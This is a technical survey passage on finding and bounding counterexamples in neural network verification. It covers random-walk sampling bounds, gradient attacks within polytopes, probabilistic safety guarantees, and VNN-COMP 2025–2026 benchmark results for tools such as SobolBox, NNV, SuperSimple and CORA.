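Sun and Chen describe the number of steps per effective sample as roughly quadratic in the dimension for the Dikin walk and its weighted variants, in line with the proofs. Walks with better proved bounds were not always faster in practice. The John walk needed more steps than the Dikin and Vaidya walks because of a larger constant factor. The Lee–Sidford walk has one of the best proved bounds, but Sun and Chen left it out of their experiments because calculating its weights took too long.

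## Probability calculations: what a run without a counterexample shows

A run of safe points is evidence that the violation fraction p is small. The upper bound it supports on p depends on the number of points and on how close they are to being independent and uniform.

### Independent points

Each uniform point is safe with probability 1 − p, so N independent points all miss the counterexamples with probability

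(1 − p)ᴺ.

Since 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ, this is at most e⁻ᵖᴺ. A run of

N = ln(1/δ) / p

points therefore misses with probability at most δ, where ln is the natural logarithm. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3.

In the triangle, p is 0.08. By the exact formula, the probability that 36 points all miss the violating region is 0.92³⁶ = 0.0497, so 36 points are enough to find a counterexample with 95% probability. The simpler formula gives 38. The table also includes the triangle with threshold 0.99, where p is 1 in 20,000, and a case with a violation fraction of one in a million.

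| Violation fraction p | Points for 95% | Points for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 36 | 83 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 138,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the probability of success from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many points, but reaching any given probability of success takes ten times as many if p is ten times smaller.

Measuring p takes far more points than finding one counterexample. The standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/N), so reducing it to a tenth of p requires about 100/p points, or 100 million when p is one in a million. For this reason, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes direct sampling as impractical for most real verification problems and uses a method designed for rare events.

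### Reading a clean run backwards

In practice the tester does not know p and has only a run of N safe points. The largest p that gives such a run a probability of at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N for large N. This is the 95% upper confidence limit on p, so after 10,000 safe points the limit is about 0.0003.

The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, at most 5% of runs will produce a limit below it. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.0003. That probability would also depend on how plausible different values of p were before the run. The limit stays above zero however large N is.

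If a verifier samples 1,000 pieces of a polytope and each has a p just above 3/N, about 50 of them will produce no counterexample by chance. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 limits at once, the verifier can set δ to 0.05/1,000 for each piece. Then ln(1/δ) is 9.9, so each piece needs 3.3 times as many points for the same limit.

One can also compute p without sampling. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls p the violation rate and describes an exact algorithm that keeps halving the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volumes of the unsafe pieces. But each piece requires calls to a complete verifier. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) notes that this soon becomes infeasible, and uses sampling instead.

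### Points from a random walk

Hit-and-run produces dependent points, so the formula (1 − p)ᴺ does not apply to them. A similar one does, with the spectral gap λ as a discount. If the walk starts at a uniform point and takes N steps, the probability that the starting point and all later points are safe is at most

(1 − p)(1 − λp)ᴺ.

*Characterization of cutoff for reversible Markov chains* (2014) proves this for reversible walks with finitely many states. For hit-and-run on a polytope, a short derivation gives the same result. Let X be a uniform point and Y the next point of the walk, and let ‖g‖² be the average of g² over the polytope.

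1. Take a function g that is zero on every counterexample. By the definition of λ, half the average of (g(Y) − g(X))² is at least λ times the variance of g. Both X and Y are uniform, so expanding the square shows that the average of g(X)g(Y) is at most ‖g‖² minus λ times the variance.
2. The variance of g is ‖g‖² minus the square of its mean. Since g is zero on a share p of the volume, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the squared mean to (1 − p)‖g‖², and the variance is at least p‖g‖². The average of g(X)g(Y) is therefore at most (1 − λp)‖g‖².
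3. A hit-and-run step averages along chords, which means that the average of g(X)g(Y) is never negative. Cauchy–Schwarz then extends the limit to pairs of functions: if g and h are both zero on the counterexamples, the average of g(X)h(Y) is at most (1 − λp)‖g‖‖h‖.
4. Let qₖ(x) be the probability that x is safe and that a walk from x stays safe for k more steps. At a safe point, qₖ₊₁ is the average of qₖ over the possible next points. So ‖qₖ₊₁‖² equals the average of qₖ₊₁(X)qₖ(Y), which is at most (1 − λp)‖qₖ₊₁‖‖qₖ‖. Each extra step thus reduces ‖qₖ‖ by a factor of 1 − λp or more.
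5. The function q₀ is 1 on the safe points and 0 elsewhere, so ‖q₀‖ is √(1 − p). The probability of missing throughout is the mean of q_N. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, this is at most √(1 − p)‖q_N‖, which gives the bound.

The derivation also covers coordinate hit-and-run. For independent points, λ is 1 and the bound becomes (1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹, as expected for N + 1 points.

Each step is therefore worth at least λ independent points, so at most ln(1/δ)/(λp) steps are needed. If λ were 0.01 for the triangle, 3,745 steps would be enough for 95%, compared with 36 independent points.

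No better bound holds for all reversible walks. A walk that jumps to a fresh uniform point with probability λ at each step, and otherwise stays put, meets the current bound exactly, because its spectral gap is λ and it moves from a safe point to a counterexample with probability λp. Hit-and-run can do better than the bound on a particular unsafe region. For finite reversible walks, *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs* (2026) improves on an older bound by Aldous and Brown by examining more closely how long the walk takes to reach the set from each starting point. A tester can't use such detail before finding the counterexamples.

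As described earlier, Kook and Vempala proved that λ is at least a constant c divided by n²C for hit-and-run on a polytope that contains a ball of radius 1, where C is the Poincaré constant. Putting this into the miss bound gives

probability of missing ≤ (1 − p) exp(−cpN / (n²C)),

so n²C ln(1/δ)/(cp) steps are enough. This combination is a derivation from the two results, and neither paper states it. For coordinate hit-and-run, n³ replaces n².

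The theorem gives no value for c, so the formula shows how the number of steps grows but cannot be used to certify an actual run. If we set c and C to 1 for illustration and p to one in a million, the formula gives 75 million steps for 5 inputs and 1.8 × 10¹² for 784 inputs. These would take about 23 seconds and 65 days at the GPU speeds assumed earlier.

### A walk that has not fully mixed

The bound assumes a uniform starting point, which a real walk has only approximately. Suppose that after some discarded steps the walk's distribution is within ε of uniform. One can then imagine a second walk that starts exactly uniformly and, except with probability ε, at the same point as the first. If both use the same random numbers from there on, they stay together. The real walk therefore misses with probability at most

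ε + (1 − p)(1 − λp)ᴺ.

*Characterization of cutoff for reversible Markov chains* uses the same coupling argument. To keep the total at 5% with ε = 1%, the second term can be at most 4%. This raises ln(1/δ) from 3.00 to 3.22, so the walk needs about 7% more steps.

The error enters only once because the run is a single continuous walk. If the tester restarts the walk for every point, each point has its own error. With ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the lower bound on a restarted walk's probability of hitting a counterexample is p − ε, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. For 3 million restarted points to have a total error of 1%, each must be within about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of uniform. This is possible because the number of steps needed grows only with log(1/ε), but the tester has to set the smaller ε in advance.

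A tester can also start from an M-warm distribution and keep the early points instead of discarding them. The probability of missing every counterexample is then at most M times the bound for a uniform start. If the tester draws the starting point uniformly from the largest ball in a 20-dimensional cube, M is 41 million, and offsetting this factor would take 17.5/(λp) extra steps. Discarding early points takes far fewer steps when p is small, because the number to discard depends on λ but not on p.

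Nobody knows ε or λ for the walk lengths used in practice, so a limit of 3/N from hit-and-run samples depends on the walk having mixed and the points being nearly independent. Effective sample sizes and comparisons between chains can make these assumptions more plausible, but they barely change when the walk cannot reach a small region, as the earlier example of the missed corner showed.

### What mixing does not affect, and which points to test

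A counterexample is valid however the walk reached it, even after a single step from the Chebyshev centre. Uniformity matters only for statements about p. Webb and colleagues report the same of their own method, in which any violation found is certain but a search that finds none gives only a statistical estimate.

A pure search should therefore test every point the walk visits. People often thin a walk before calculating averages, keeping only every k-th point so that the kept points are more nearly independent. In a search, thinning can't find a counterexample that testing every visited point would miss, and it can skip the only counterexample in the run.

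The only reason to skip points is to save computing time. This applies to coordinate steps on the image network, where evaluating a point takes longer than taking a step. Each step changes a single pixel, so testing fewer points lets the walk travel farther in the same time.

### Why blind sampling fails in many dimensions

Suppose a network has 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and outputs their sum. The output is unsafe when it exceeds 392, half the largest possible sum.

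Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded numbers is far from its mean. Write S for the sum at a uniform random point. For any s > 0, the quantity exp(s(S − 392)) is above 1 whenever S exceeds 392, so p is at most its average. The inputs are independent, so the average of exp(sS) is a product of 784 factors, one for each input. For a number between −1 and 1 with mean zero, each factor is at most exp(s²/2). Therefore

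p ≤ exp(784s²/2 − 392s).

The right side is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals exp(98 − 196) = exp(−98), or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴³. The true value of p is far smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for distributions that put all their probability at −1 and 1. Repeating the calculation with the exact factor for a uniform input, (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/(2s), gives p below 10⁻¹³⁹.

Even with Hoeffding's figure, a 95% chance of a hit requires at least 10⁴³ points. A computer testing 10¹² points a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹ by now.

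Yet the counterexamples are easy to find with the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. Every entry is 1 here, so a step in the direction of the gradient's sign increases every input. Adding 0.51 to each input at the centre of the cube gives a sum of 399.84, which is unsafe. Gradient attacks search using such steps. They can also fail, as in the triangle, where the output is 0 at every safe point and the gradient there gives no direction to follow.

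Random points miss the unsafe region because their positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Their sum is typically about 16 above or below zero, whereas the gradient step moves all 784 inputs the same way. The nearest unsafe point is at a Euclidean distance of 392/√784 = 14 from the centre. Most random points are farther out, typically at 16.2, but hardly any lie in the direction of the unsafe region.

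Trained classifiers behave similarly. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers that fail under worst-case changes to the input are relatively robust to random noise, and proves bounds that depend on the curvature of the boundary between two classes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs can tolerate random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial change it can tolerate. As the number of inputs grows in this example, the tolerable adversarial change stays the same size, while the tolerable random noise increases.

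The same relation gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise, and this distance can be small even when the error rate is low. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers a linear model that makes errors 1% of the time when each input receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. The nearest error is then only 0.23 away, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With 784 inputs, the noise has a typical length of 2.8. Even at an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is only 0.48 away. The paper found that image classifiers closely followed the relation predicted for a linear model.

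*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a version that does not depend on the model, for inputs on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Among all error sets of a given size, a round cap has the largest average distance from points on the sphere. In 784 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins only about 0.08 radii from the equator, and most of the surface is also near the equator. The average distance to the cap is therefore small, and the average distance to any other error set of that size is no larger.

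### What "probably safe" means

Several tools report a probability of safety instead of a proof. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that takes a network, a safe set of outputs, and inputs sampled from a distribution the user chooses. The user also sets a tolerated violation probability Δ and an error probability β. A positive answer means that, with confidence 1 − β, an input drawn from that distribution gives a safe output with probability at least 1 − Δ. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the samples were unrepresentative. If 1 − β and 1 − Δ are both 99.9%, up to one input in a thousand may still be unsafe.

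The toolbox uses two formulas for the number of samples. The first comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For each output, SAVER calculates a signed distance to the edge of the safe set, negative inside and positive outside. With confidence 1 − β, the observed distribution of these distances is within ε of the true one at every value if

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

The second comes from scenario optimisation, which solves a problem with sampled constraints in place of the full set. SAVER looks for the smallest enlargement of the safe set that contains all sampled outputs. One parameter describes the enlargement, and the required number is

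N ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

With Δ, β and ε all equal to 0.001, the DKW formula requires 3,800,452 samples and the scenario formula 12,510. The DKW number grows with 1/ε² because it controls the error over the whole distribution. Controlling only the share beyond the most extreme sample, as the scenario formula does, takes a number that grows with 1/Δ. For this particular question, 6,905 samples are enough, because the probability that more than a share Δ of the distribution lies above the largest of N sampled distances is at most (1 − Δ)ᴺ, the same formula as for a clean run, and this first falls below 0.001 at N = 6,905.

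The two methods can give very different safe sets. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested a network with four inputs drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. Both methods confirmed that the output stays within a radius of 20,000 with probability 0.999. When the researchers used the methods to shrink the radius, the scenario method gave about 16,200 and the DKW method about 770. The larger radius has to contain the most extreme of 12,510 outputs, while the smaller one leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of the samples. With ε = 0.001, the DKW inequality guarantees a probability of only 0.998 for the smaller set, slightly below the target of 0.999.

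In another test, SAVER added normally distributed noise to every pixel of a handwritten 7 to check whether a classifier still recognised it 99% of the time, which it did not. The DKW method needed 38,005 samples and the scenario method 1,251. In both methods, the required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs, so an image network needs no more samples than a control network for the same guarantee.

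That independence from dimension is also a weakness. In the 784-input example above, 12,510 uniform points would almost certainly all be safe, and the tool would correctly report a safety probability of at least 99.9%, even though a single gradient step reaches a violation. SAVER's examples use Cauchy and normal distributions, but its formulas also apply to independent uniform points from a polytope. They overstate confidence when the points come from one continuous hit-and-run walk, because those points are dependent.

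*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) classifies as "unverifiable from samples" the claim that at most a given share of an input's neighbours are misclassified, because a finite sample can support it only with less than 100% confidence. This is correct, but it applies to every statistical estimate, and making β tiny takes few extra samples. The choice of input distribution is a more serious limitation.

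### Is a small violation fraction good enough?

Webb and colleagues argue that for many applications it is useful to know the violation fraction, the proportion of inputs that violate the property. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network is unlikely to be perfect and would be too large for a complete verifier, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. A single counterexample does not help much with that decision, because the violation fraction could be one in ten or one in a billion.

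Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, make a related argument about systems that nobody is attacking. The inputs to such a system come from some real-world process, and a failure on an input that this process almost never produces may be acceptable. They require that two nearby inputs drawn from the real distribution give similar outputs with high probability. In a separate position paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, they add that training is itself random, so a network that behaves correctly on every possible input is unlikely to exist.

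*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also shows that insisting on worst-case robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy and require arbitrarily many training examples. For some classes of problems, tolerating a tiny share of violations removes almost all of these drawbacks.

How small p has to be depends on how often the system runs. If a controller makes ten decisions a second on independent uniform inputs, a p of 0.0003, the upper limit after 10,000 safe points, would mean a violation every five and a half minutes on average. A p of one in a million would mean one about every 28 hours. Neither rate would be acceptable for many control systems, and plain sampling needs very long runs to establish much smaller limits.

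The argument for a small p fails against an adversary, because an attacker picks the input and has no reason to pick it uniformly. Mangal and colleagues accept that a worst-case requirement can make sense under some threat models. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. The table gives its results for one image classifier design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

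| Training | Correct without noise | Still correct, uniform noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, uniform noise up to 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| With gradient attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks. The last two networks differ by half a percentage point under the smaller noise, so a test with random points would have rated them almost equal, but under AutoAttack one classifies nearly half of the images correctly and the other none.

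Zhang and colleagues still consider the probabilistic measure more relevant to most real applications. They found that training against attacks usually improves robustness to random noise too, but the reverse is not true. The main drawback of training against attacks is a drop in ordinary accuracy, 11 percentage points here.

Even without an adversary, real inputs are rarely uniform over the polytope. In the triangle, p is 0.08, but every point with x > 0.8 is a counterexample, so a system that operates only in that corner always fails. If the density of the real inputs is at most K times the uniform density, the real failure rate is at most Kp. Suppose each input uses only half of its permitted range. For a box with 5 inputs, K is then at least 32. If the real inputs are uniform within the smaller box, K is exactly 32, and a limit of 0.0003 on p limits the failure rate to about 1%. With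 784 inputs, K is about 10²³⁶, and the limit on p no longer gives any useful limit on the failure rate.

A tester with a good model of the real inputs can sample from that model instead. The limit of 3/N then applies directly to the failure rate in use, as long as the inputs keep following the model. Webb and colleagues allow any input distribution for this reason, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses their definition. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest substituting a standard one, which brings back the problem of K. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk for when the distribution of disturbances is unknown.

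## Verifier experiments: how often sampling finds counterexamples

Experiments with verification tools show how many known violations sampling finds on problems that researchers use. They allow a rough comparison between sampling and other search methods, but they don't measure the violation fraction p, and few isolate the sampling step.

### PEREGRiNN

PEREGRiNN, Khedr and colleagues' complete verifier, samples points uniformly before it splits the problem. If none is a counterexample, it fixes neurons as active or inactive, and after each choice it solves a convex program to check whether the remaining neurons could still produce an unsafe output.

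The tests used 50 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Combining each image with three networks (with 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLU neurons) and two limits on the change per pixel (0.02 and 0.05) gave 300 tests. In each test, the verifier had to determine whether any allowed change to the image altered the network's answer. With 300 seconds per test, PEREGRiNN finished 206 tests, compared with 172 for nnenum, 159 for Venus, 149 for Neurify and 125 for Marabou.

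These totals don't show how much the sampling helped, because they combine the tests settled by a sampled point with those settled by the main algorithm. Khedr and colleagues also ran ablations on 200 of the tests, changing one part of the tool at a time, but they changed only the objective of the convex program and the order in which the tool fixes neurons. They never switched the sampling off. The comparison with nnenum is also uneven, because they ran nnenum without its own search for adversarial examples. The tests didn't need a polytope sampler either, since all 300 input sets are boxes.

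### Tools that start with sampled points

Some VNN-COMP entrants also begin with sampled points. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of inputs. If it finds no violation, it computes a set that encloses all possible outputs, then tighter enclosures, and finally the exact set of outputs if feasible. The team doesn't state how NNV chooses its sample points. The exact calculation can also produce counterexamples, so some of the violations NNV reports may not come from sampling.

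SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation throughout. Its 2026 version works as follows:

1. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, extracts a lower and an upper limit for each input.
2. SobolBox runs the network on evenly spread points, called Sobol points, and stops if one is a counterexample.
3. Around the points with the most extreme outputs, it searches for still more extreme ones. It uses a particle swarm, in which many points move through the box towards the best ones found so far, and a local optimiser.
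4. It searches near the resulting optima with Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decisions and no derivatives.
5. If there is still no counterexample, it may answer "holds" on the basis of the range of outputs it reached.

BoxRL-NNV is a similar tool that starts with Latin hypercube points. A Latin hypercube sample of N points in a box has exactly one point in each interval when the range of any input is divided into N equal intervals. Suppose every point with the first input in the top 1% of its range is a counterexample. A Latin hypercube sample of 100 points always includes one, while 100 independent uniform points include at least one with probability 63%. The first 2ᵏ Sobol points have the same property for 2ᵏ intervals, and they are also spread evenly over combinations of inputs.

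The advantage of Latin hypercube sampling over independent sampling shrinks when a violation requires several inputs to be extreme at once. If three inputs must all be in the top tenth of their ranges, the counterexamples fill a thousandth of the box. A Latin hypercube sample of 1,000 points then has about a 63% chance of finding one, the same as 1,000 independent points.

Both constructions require each input to have its own fixed range, so they work only in boxes. In a polytope with slanted walls, they have the same losses as rejection sampling from a surrounding box. Of the tools described here, only PEREGRiNN uses a sampler designed for general polytopes.

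### Violations found in 2025 and 2026

An instance in these competitions is one network with one property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that SobolBox found counterexamples in 317 instances, NNV in 354, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, in 1,082. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The totals exaggerate SobolBox's disadvantage, because it entered only 9 of the 16 benchmarks in the main track.

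In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again with 1,182 violated instances. NNV's count rose to 963, although its team described the search in the same words as the year before. SobolBox found 355. The table shows violated instances by benchmark, from the results Ladner and colleagues published. SuperSimple uses a gradient attack, and CORA computes with sets of inputs. A dash means the results don't list the tool for that benchmark.

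| Benchmark | Inputs | SobolBox | NNV | SuperSimple | CORA | Most by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 2 | 12 | 12 | – | 12 | 12 |
| Cersyve (control safety) | 2–6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 42 | 47 | 38 | 47 | 47 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 5 | 10 | 11 | – | 7 | 12 |
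| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 203 | 645 | 662 | 639 | 662 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 2–100 | 49 | 50 | 34 | 49 | 50 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 22–402 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – | 6 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 17 | 17 | – | 0 | 17 |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Metaroom (camera movement) | 5,376 | 4 | 4 | – | 0 | 6 |
| ReluSplitter (mixed) | 5–3,000 | – | 6 | 24 | – | 24 |
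| CORA benchmark (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | – | 104 | 126 | 119 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | – | 12 | 33 | – | 33 |
| Certified training (photographs) | 3,072 or more | – | 3 | 11 | – | 11 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | – | 17 | 29 | 10 | 29 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | – | 10 | 35 | – | 39 |

SobolBox has results on 11 benchmarks. Adding up the highest number of counterexamples any tool found on each one gives 827, and SobolBox found 43% of that total. Most of the shortfall is on SafeNLP. Without that benchmark, SobolBox found 152 of 165, or 92%.

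SafeNLP has 30 inputs and a time limit of 20 seconds. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found some counterexamples in less than half a second, but its "holds" answers typically took more than a minute. If the optimisation steps take as long on SafeNLP, they cannot finish within the limit. The 203 counterexamples SobolBox found there, 31% of the known violations, would then probably be close to what evenly spread points find with little refinement.

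Good results on benchmarks with hundreds of inputs can be misleading, because often only a few inputs vary. In Collins RUL, the robustness properties vary between 2 and 16 inputs. In Dist Shift, 784 of the 792 inputs are a fixed image, and only the 8 that describe the distortion vary. This doesn't explain the Metaroom results as easily, because the properties there set limits for every pixel. SobolBox still found four of six violations, possibly through its local optimiser.

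How a benchmark is built also affects how easily counterexamples are found. The proposer of TLLVerifyBench sets the output limits at random, guided by sampled outputs, and says that this favours instances with counterexamples, so sampling should do well there. The proposers of ml4acopf instead adjusted the allowed changes by checking whether a simple gradient attack easily found a violation, and they say that the final benchmark withstands that attack. SuperSimple's score of 0 on ml4acopf is therefore weak evidence about how gradient attacks perform on ordinary problems.

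### Benchmarks where inputs constrain each other

Most of these input sets are boxes. One likely exception is the 2026 benchmark Monotonic ACAS Xu, which exists only in the newer VNN-LIB 2.0 format. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of it, but its name suggests pairs of inputs x and x′ with x at most x′, as in the earlier monotonicity example. All 50 instances have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck found all of them, and CORA found 47. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers wrote it with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

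If NNV found its 50 counterexamples by sampling, violations are probably common in this benchmark. But this would not show that hit-and-run is useful, because the input pairs (x, x′) are easy to sample directly. If each coordinate of x must be at most the same coordinate of x′, a program can draw two numbers for each coordinate and assign the smaller to x and the larger to x′.

On another new benchmark, which covers adaptive cruise control with nonlinear conditions, PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 violations and NNV found one. SobolBox has no results on either benchmark because it reads only version 1.0 of the format. None of these counts measures the effect of uniform sampling from a slanted polytope separately from other methods.

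### How a gradient attack stays inside a polytope

A gradient attack needs a function g(x) that is larger the closer the output is to the unsafe set, and positive when the output is unsafe. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point of the input set and repeats two steps:

1. Move a short distance in a direction that increases g, usually the sign of its gradient.
2. If the new point y lies outside the input set, replace it with the nearest point inside.

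In a box, the second step only has to clip each out-of-range input to its nearest limit. In a general polytope, it has to find the point z that minimises ‖z − y‖² subject to Az ≤ b, which is a quadratic program and takes much more computation than clipping.

Clipping each input to its range doesn't always keep an attack inside a polytope with slanted sides. Suppose an attack on the triangle used throughout starts at (0.4, 0.4) and adds 0.3 to both inputs, reaching (0.7, 0.7). Clipping leaves this point unchanged because both values lie between 0 and 1, but their sum is 1.4 and the triangle allows at most 1. The nearest point in the triangle is (0.5, 0.5).

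The Frank–Wolfe method avoids the projection by solving a linear program instead. At the current point x, the attack finds the point v of the polytope that maximises ∇g(x)·v, then moves part of the way from x to v. The new point stays in the polytope because the polytope is convex.

For the triangle example, let g = x − y − 0.6 be the neuron's value before the ReLU. The gradient of g is (1, −1) everywhere, so the attack has a direction to follow even at safe points, where the gradient after the ReLU is zero. The linear program gives v = (1, 0). Moving three quarters of the way from (0.2, 0.3) to v gives (0.8, 0.075), where x − y is 0.725 and the property fails. The first hit-and-run step from the same starting point has only about a 2% chance of finding a violation.

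An attack can also reuse the chord calculation from hit-and-run to find how far it can move along the gradient before it reaches a face of the polytope, and stop there. To continue, it has to remove the part of the gradient that points out through the face and move along the face. With equality constraints, the substitution x = x₀ + Nw from the section on samplers also works, and the gradient with respect to w is Nᵀ∇g.

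A gradient attack can end at a local maximum of g that is still safe, so programs usually start it from several points. Hit-and-run sampling can provide these points in any polytope, and they don't have to be exactly uniformly distributed.

### Gradient attacks compared with sampling

SuperSimple gives a fairly clean measure of how well gradient attacks find counterexamples. Its developer built it as a simple baseline that runs PGD and then computes bounds to try to prove the property. Computing bounds can't find violations, so every counterexample SuperSimple reports comes from PGD. It found 1,007 violated instances in 2026, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN.

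The last six benchmarks in the table mostly have hundreds or thousands of inputs. If the highest count on each benchmark is taken as the total, SuperSimple found 258 of their 263 violations and NNV found 152. NNV did far better on the CORA benchmark (104 of 127) than on the photographs in CIFAR-100 (12 of 33) and TinyImageNet (10 of 39). Without knowing how NNV picks its points, we can't tell whether uniform points would have found as many.

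Sampling can do better when there are few inputs. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found 42 of 47 violations, while SuperSimple and n2v, a newer tool from the NNV team that also uses PGD, each found 38. In one instance, SobolBox took 0.42 seconds to find a counterexample that the other two missed. The numbers are small, and SobolBox adds optimisation to its samples, but the results show that a gradient attack shouldn't be the only search when there are five inputs.

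SAT ReLU is an extreme case for uniform sampling. Each instance encodes a logic formula with 2 to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. One output shows whether the inputs satisfy the formula, and another rises above its limit if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The counterexamples are therefore corners of the input box. Corners have no volume, so uniform sampling would miss them in all 50 instances that have counterexamples.

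SobolBox nevertheless found 49 of the 50. For benchmarks like this, it rounds its points to 0 or 1 and then uses a discrete optimiser. Clipping, which sets any input beyond its limit to that limit, can also take a gradient attack exactly to a corner. n2v found all 50, but SuperSimple found only 34, so an attack that reaches corners can still fail by reaching the wrong ones.

### Narrowing the input set: CORA

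CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, doesn't test points one at a time. It represents a whole set of inputs as a zonotope, which consists of the points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

CORA computes an enclosure of all outputs the network can produce from the input set. It then uses the unsafe set to work out which inputs could still be counterexamples and discards the rest. If the enclosure is correct, the discarded inputs include no counterexamples. CORA repeats this process on the smaller set, and also splits inputs and neurons.

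The triangle shows how much such a step can help a sampler. A counterexample has x − y > 0.6. Since y is at least 0, x must be above 0.6, and since x + y is at most 1, y must be below 0.2. These two limits leave a region with an area of 0.06, of which the counterexamples fill 0.04, so the violation fraction rises from 8% in the whole triangle to 67% in this region. The gain is larger when p is small, but for a deep network the enclosures are looser and remove less.

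CORA found 946 violated instances in 2025 and 898 in 2026. On ACAS Xu, it found all 47 violations, nine more than SuperSimple. But SuperSimple found more on SafeNLP (662 against 639), on CORA's own benchmark (126 against 119) and on MalBeWare (29 against 10). CORA found none of the 17 violations in Collins RUL, although it proved all 45 properties that hold there. The published counts therefore don't show that CORA is generally better than gradient attacks at finding counterexamples. Its main advantage over attacks and sampling is that the same calculation can also prove a property.

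### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that are hard to find

Most benchmarks are limited as tests of a search method because, when no tool finds a counterexample or proves the property, nobody knows whether a counterexample exists. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to address this and to catch verifiers that wrongly answer "holds". Its tasks are synthetic, and some contain planted counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD have difficulty finding.

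The 2026 edition has 60 instances with two networks, an ordinary feedforward network and a residual network, which has connections that skip layers. The inputs have about 12,000 dimensions.

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
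| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

At least 45 instances have a counterexample, and SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of them. The planting clearly worked against a simple attack, but it worked much less well against the best verifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 instances and proved that none exist for 14 others, leaving one unresolved.

SobolBox did not enter this benchmark. NNV entered the whole main track but doesn't appear in these results. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every instance of a benchmark, so NNV's initial simulations apparently found no counterexamples, which is unsurprising with 12,000 inputs.

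### Wrong "holds" answers

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If a tool's "holds" answer is wrong with probability q, its expected score is 10(1 − q) − 150q. This is positive only if q is below 1/16, or 6.25%. Otherwise, "unknown" is the better answer, because it scores zero.

SobolBox takes this risk whenever it answers "holds", because it has no proof. In the 2025 main track, the judges accepted 1,122 of its "holds" answers and counted 55 of its results as wrong. Even if all 55 were false "holds" answers, the error rate for those answers would be 4.7%, just low enough for them to raise its score on average.

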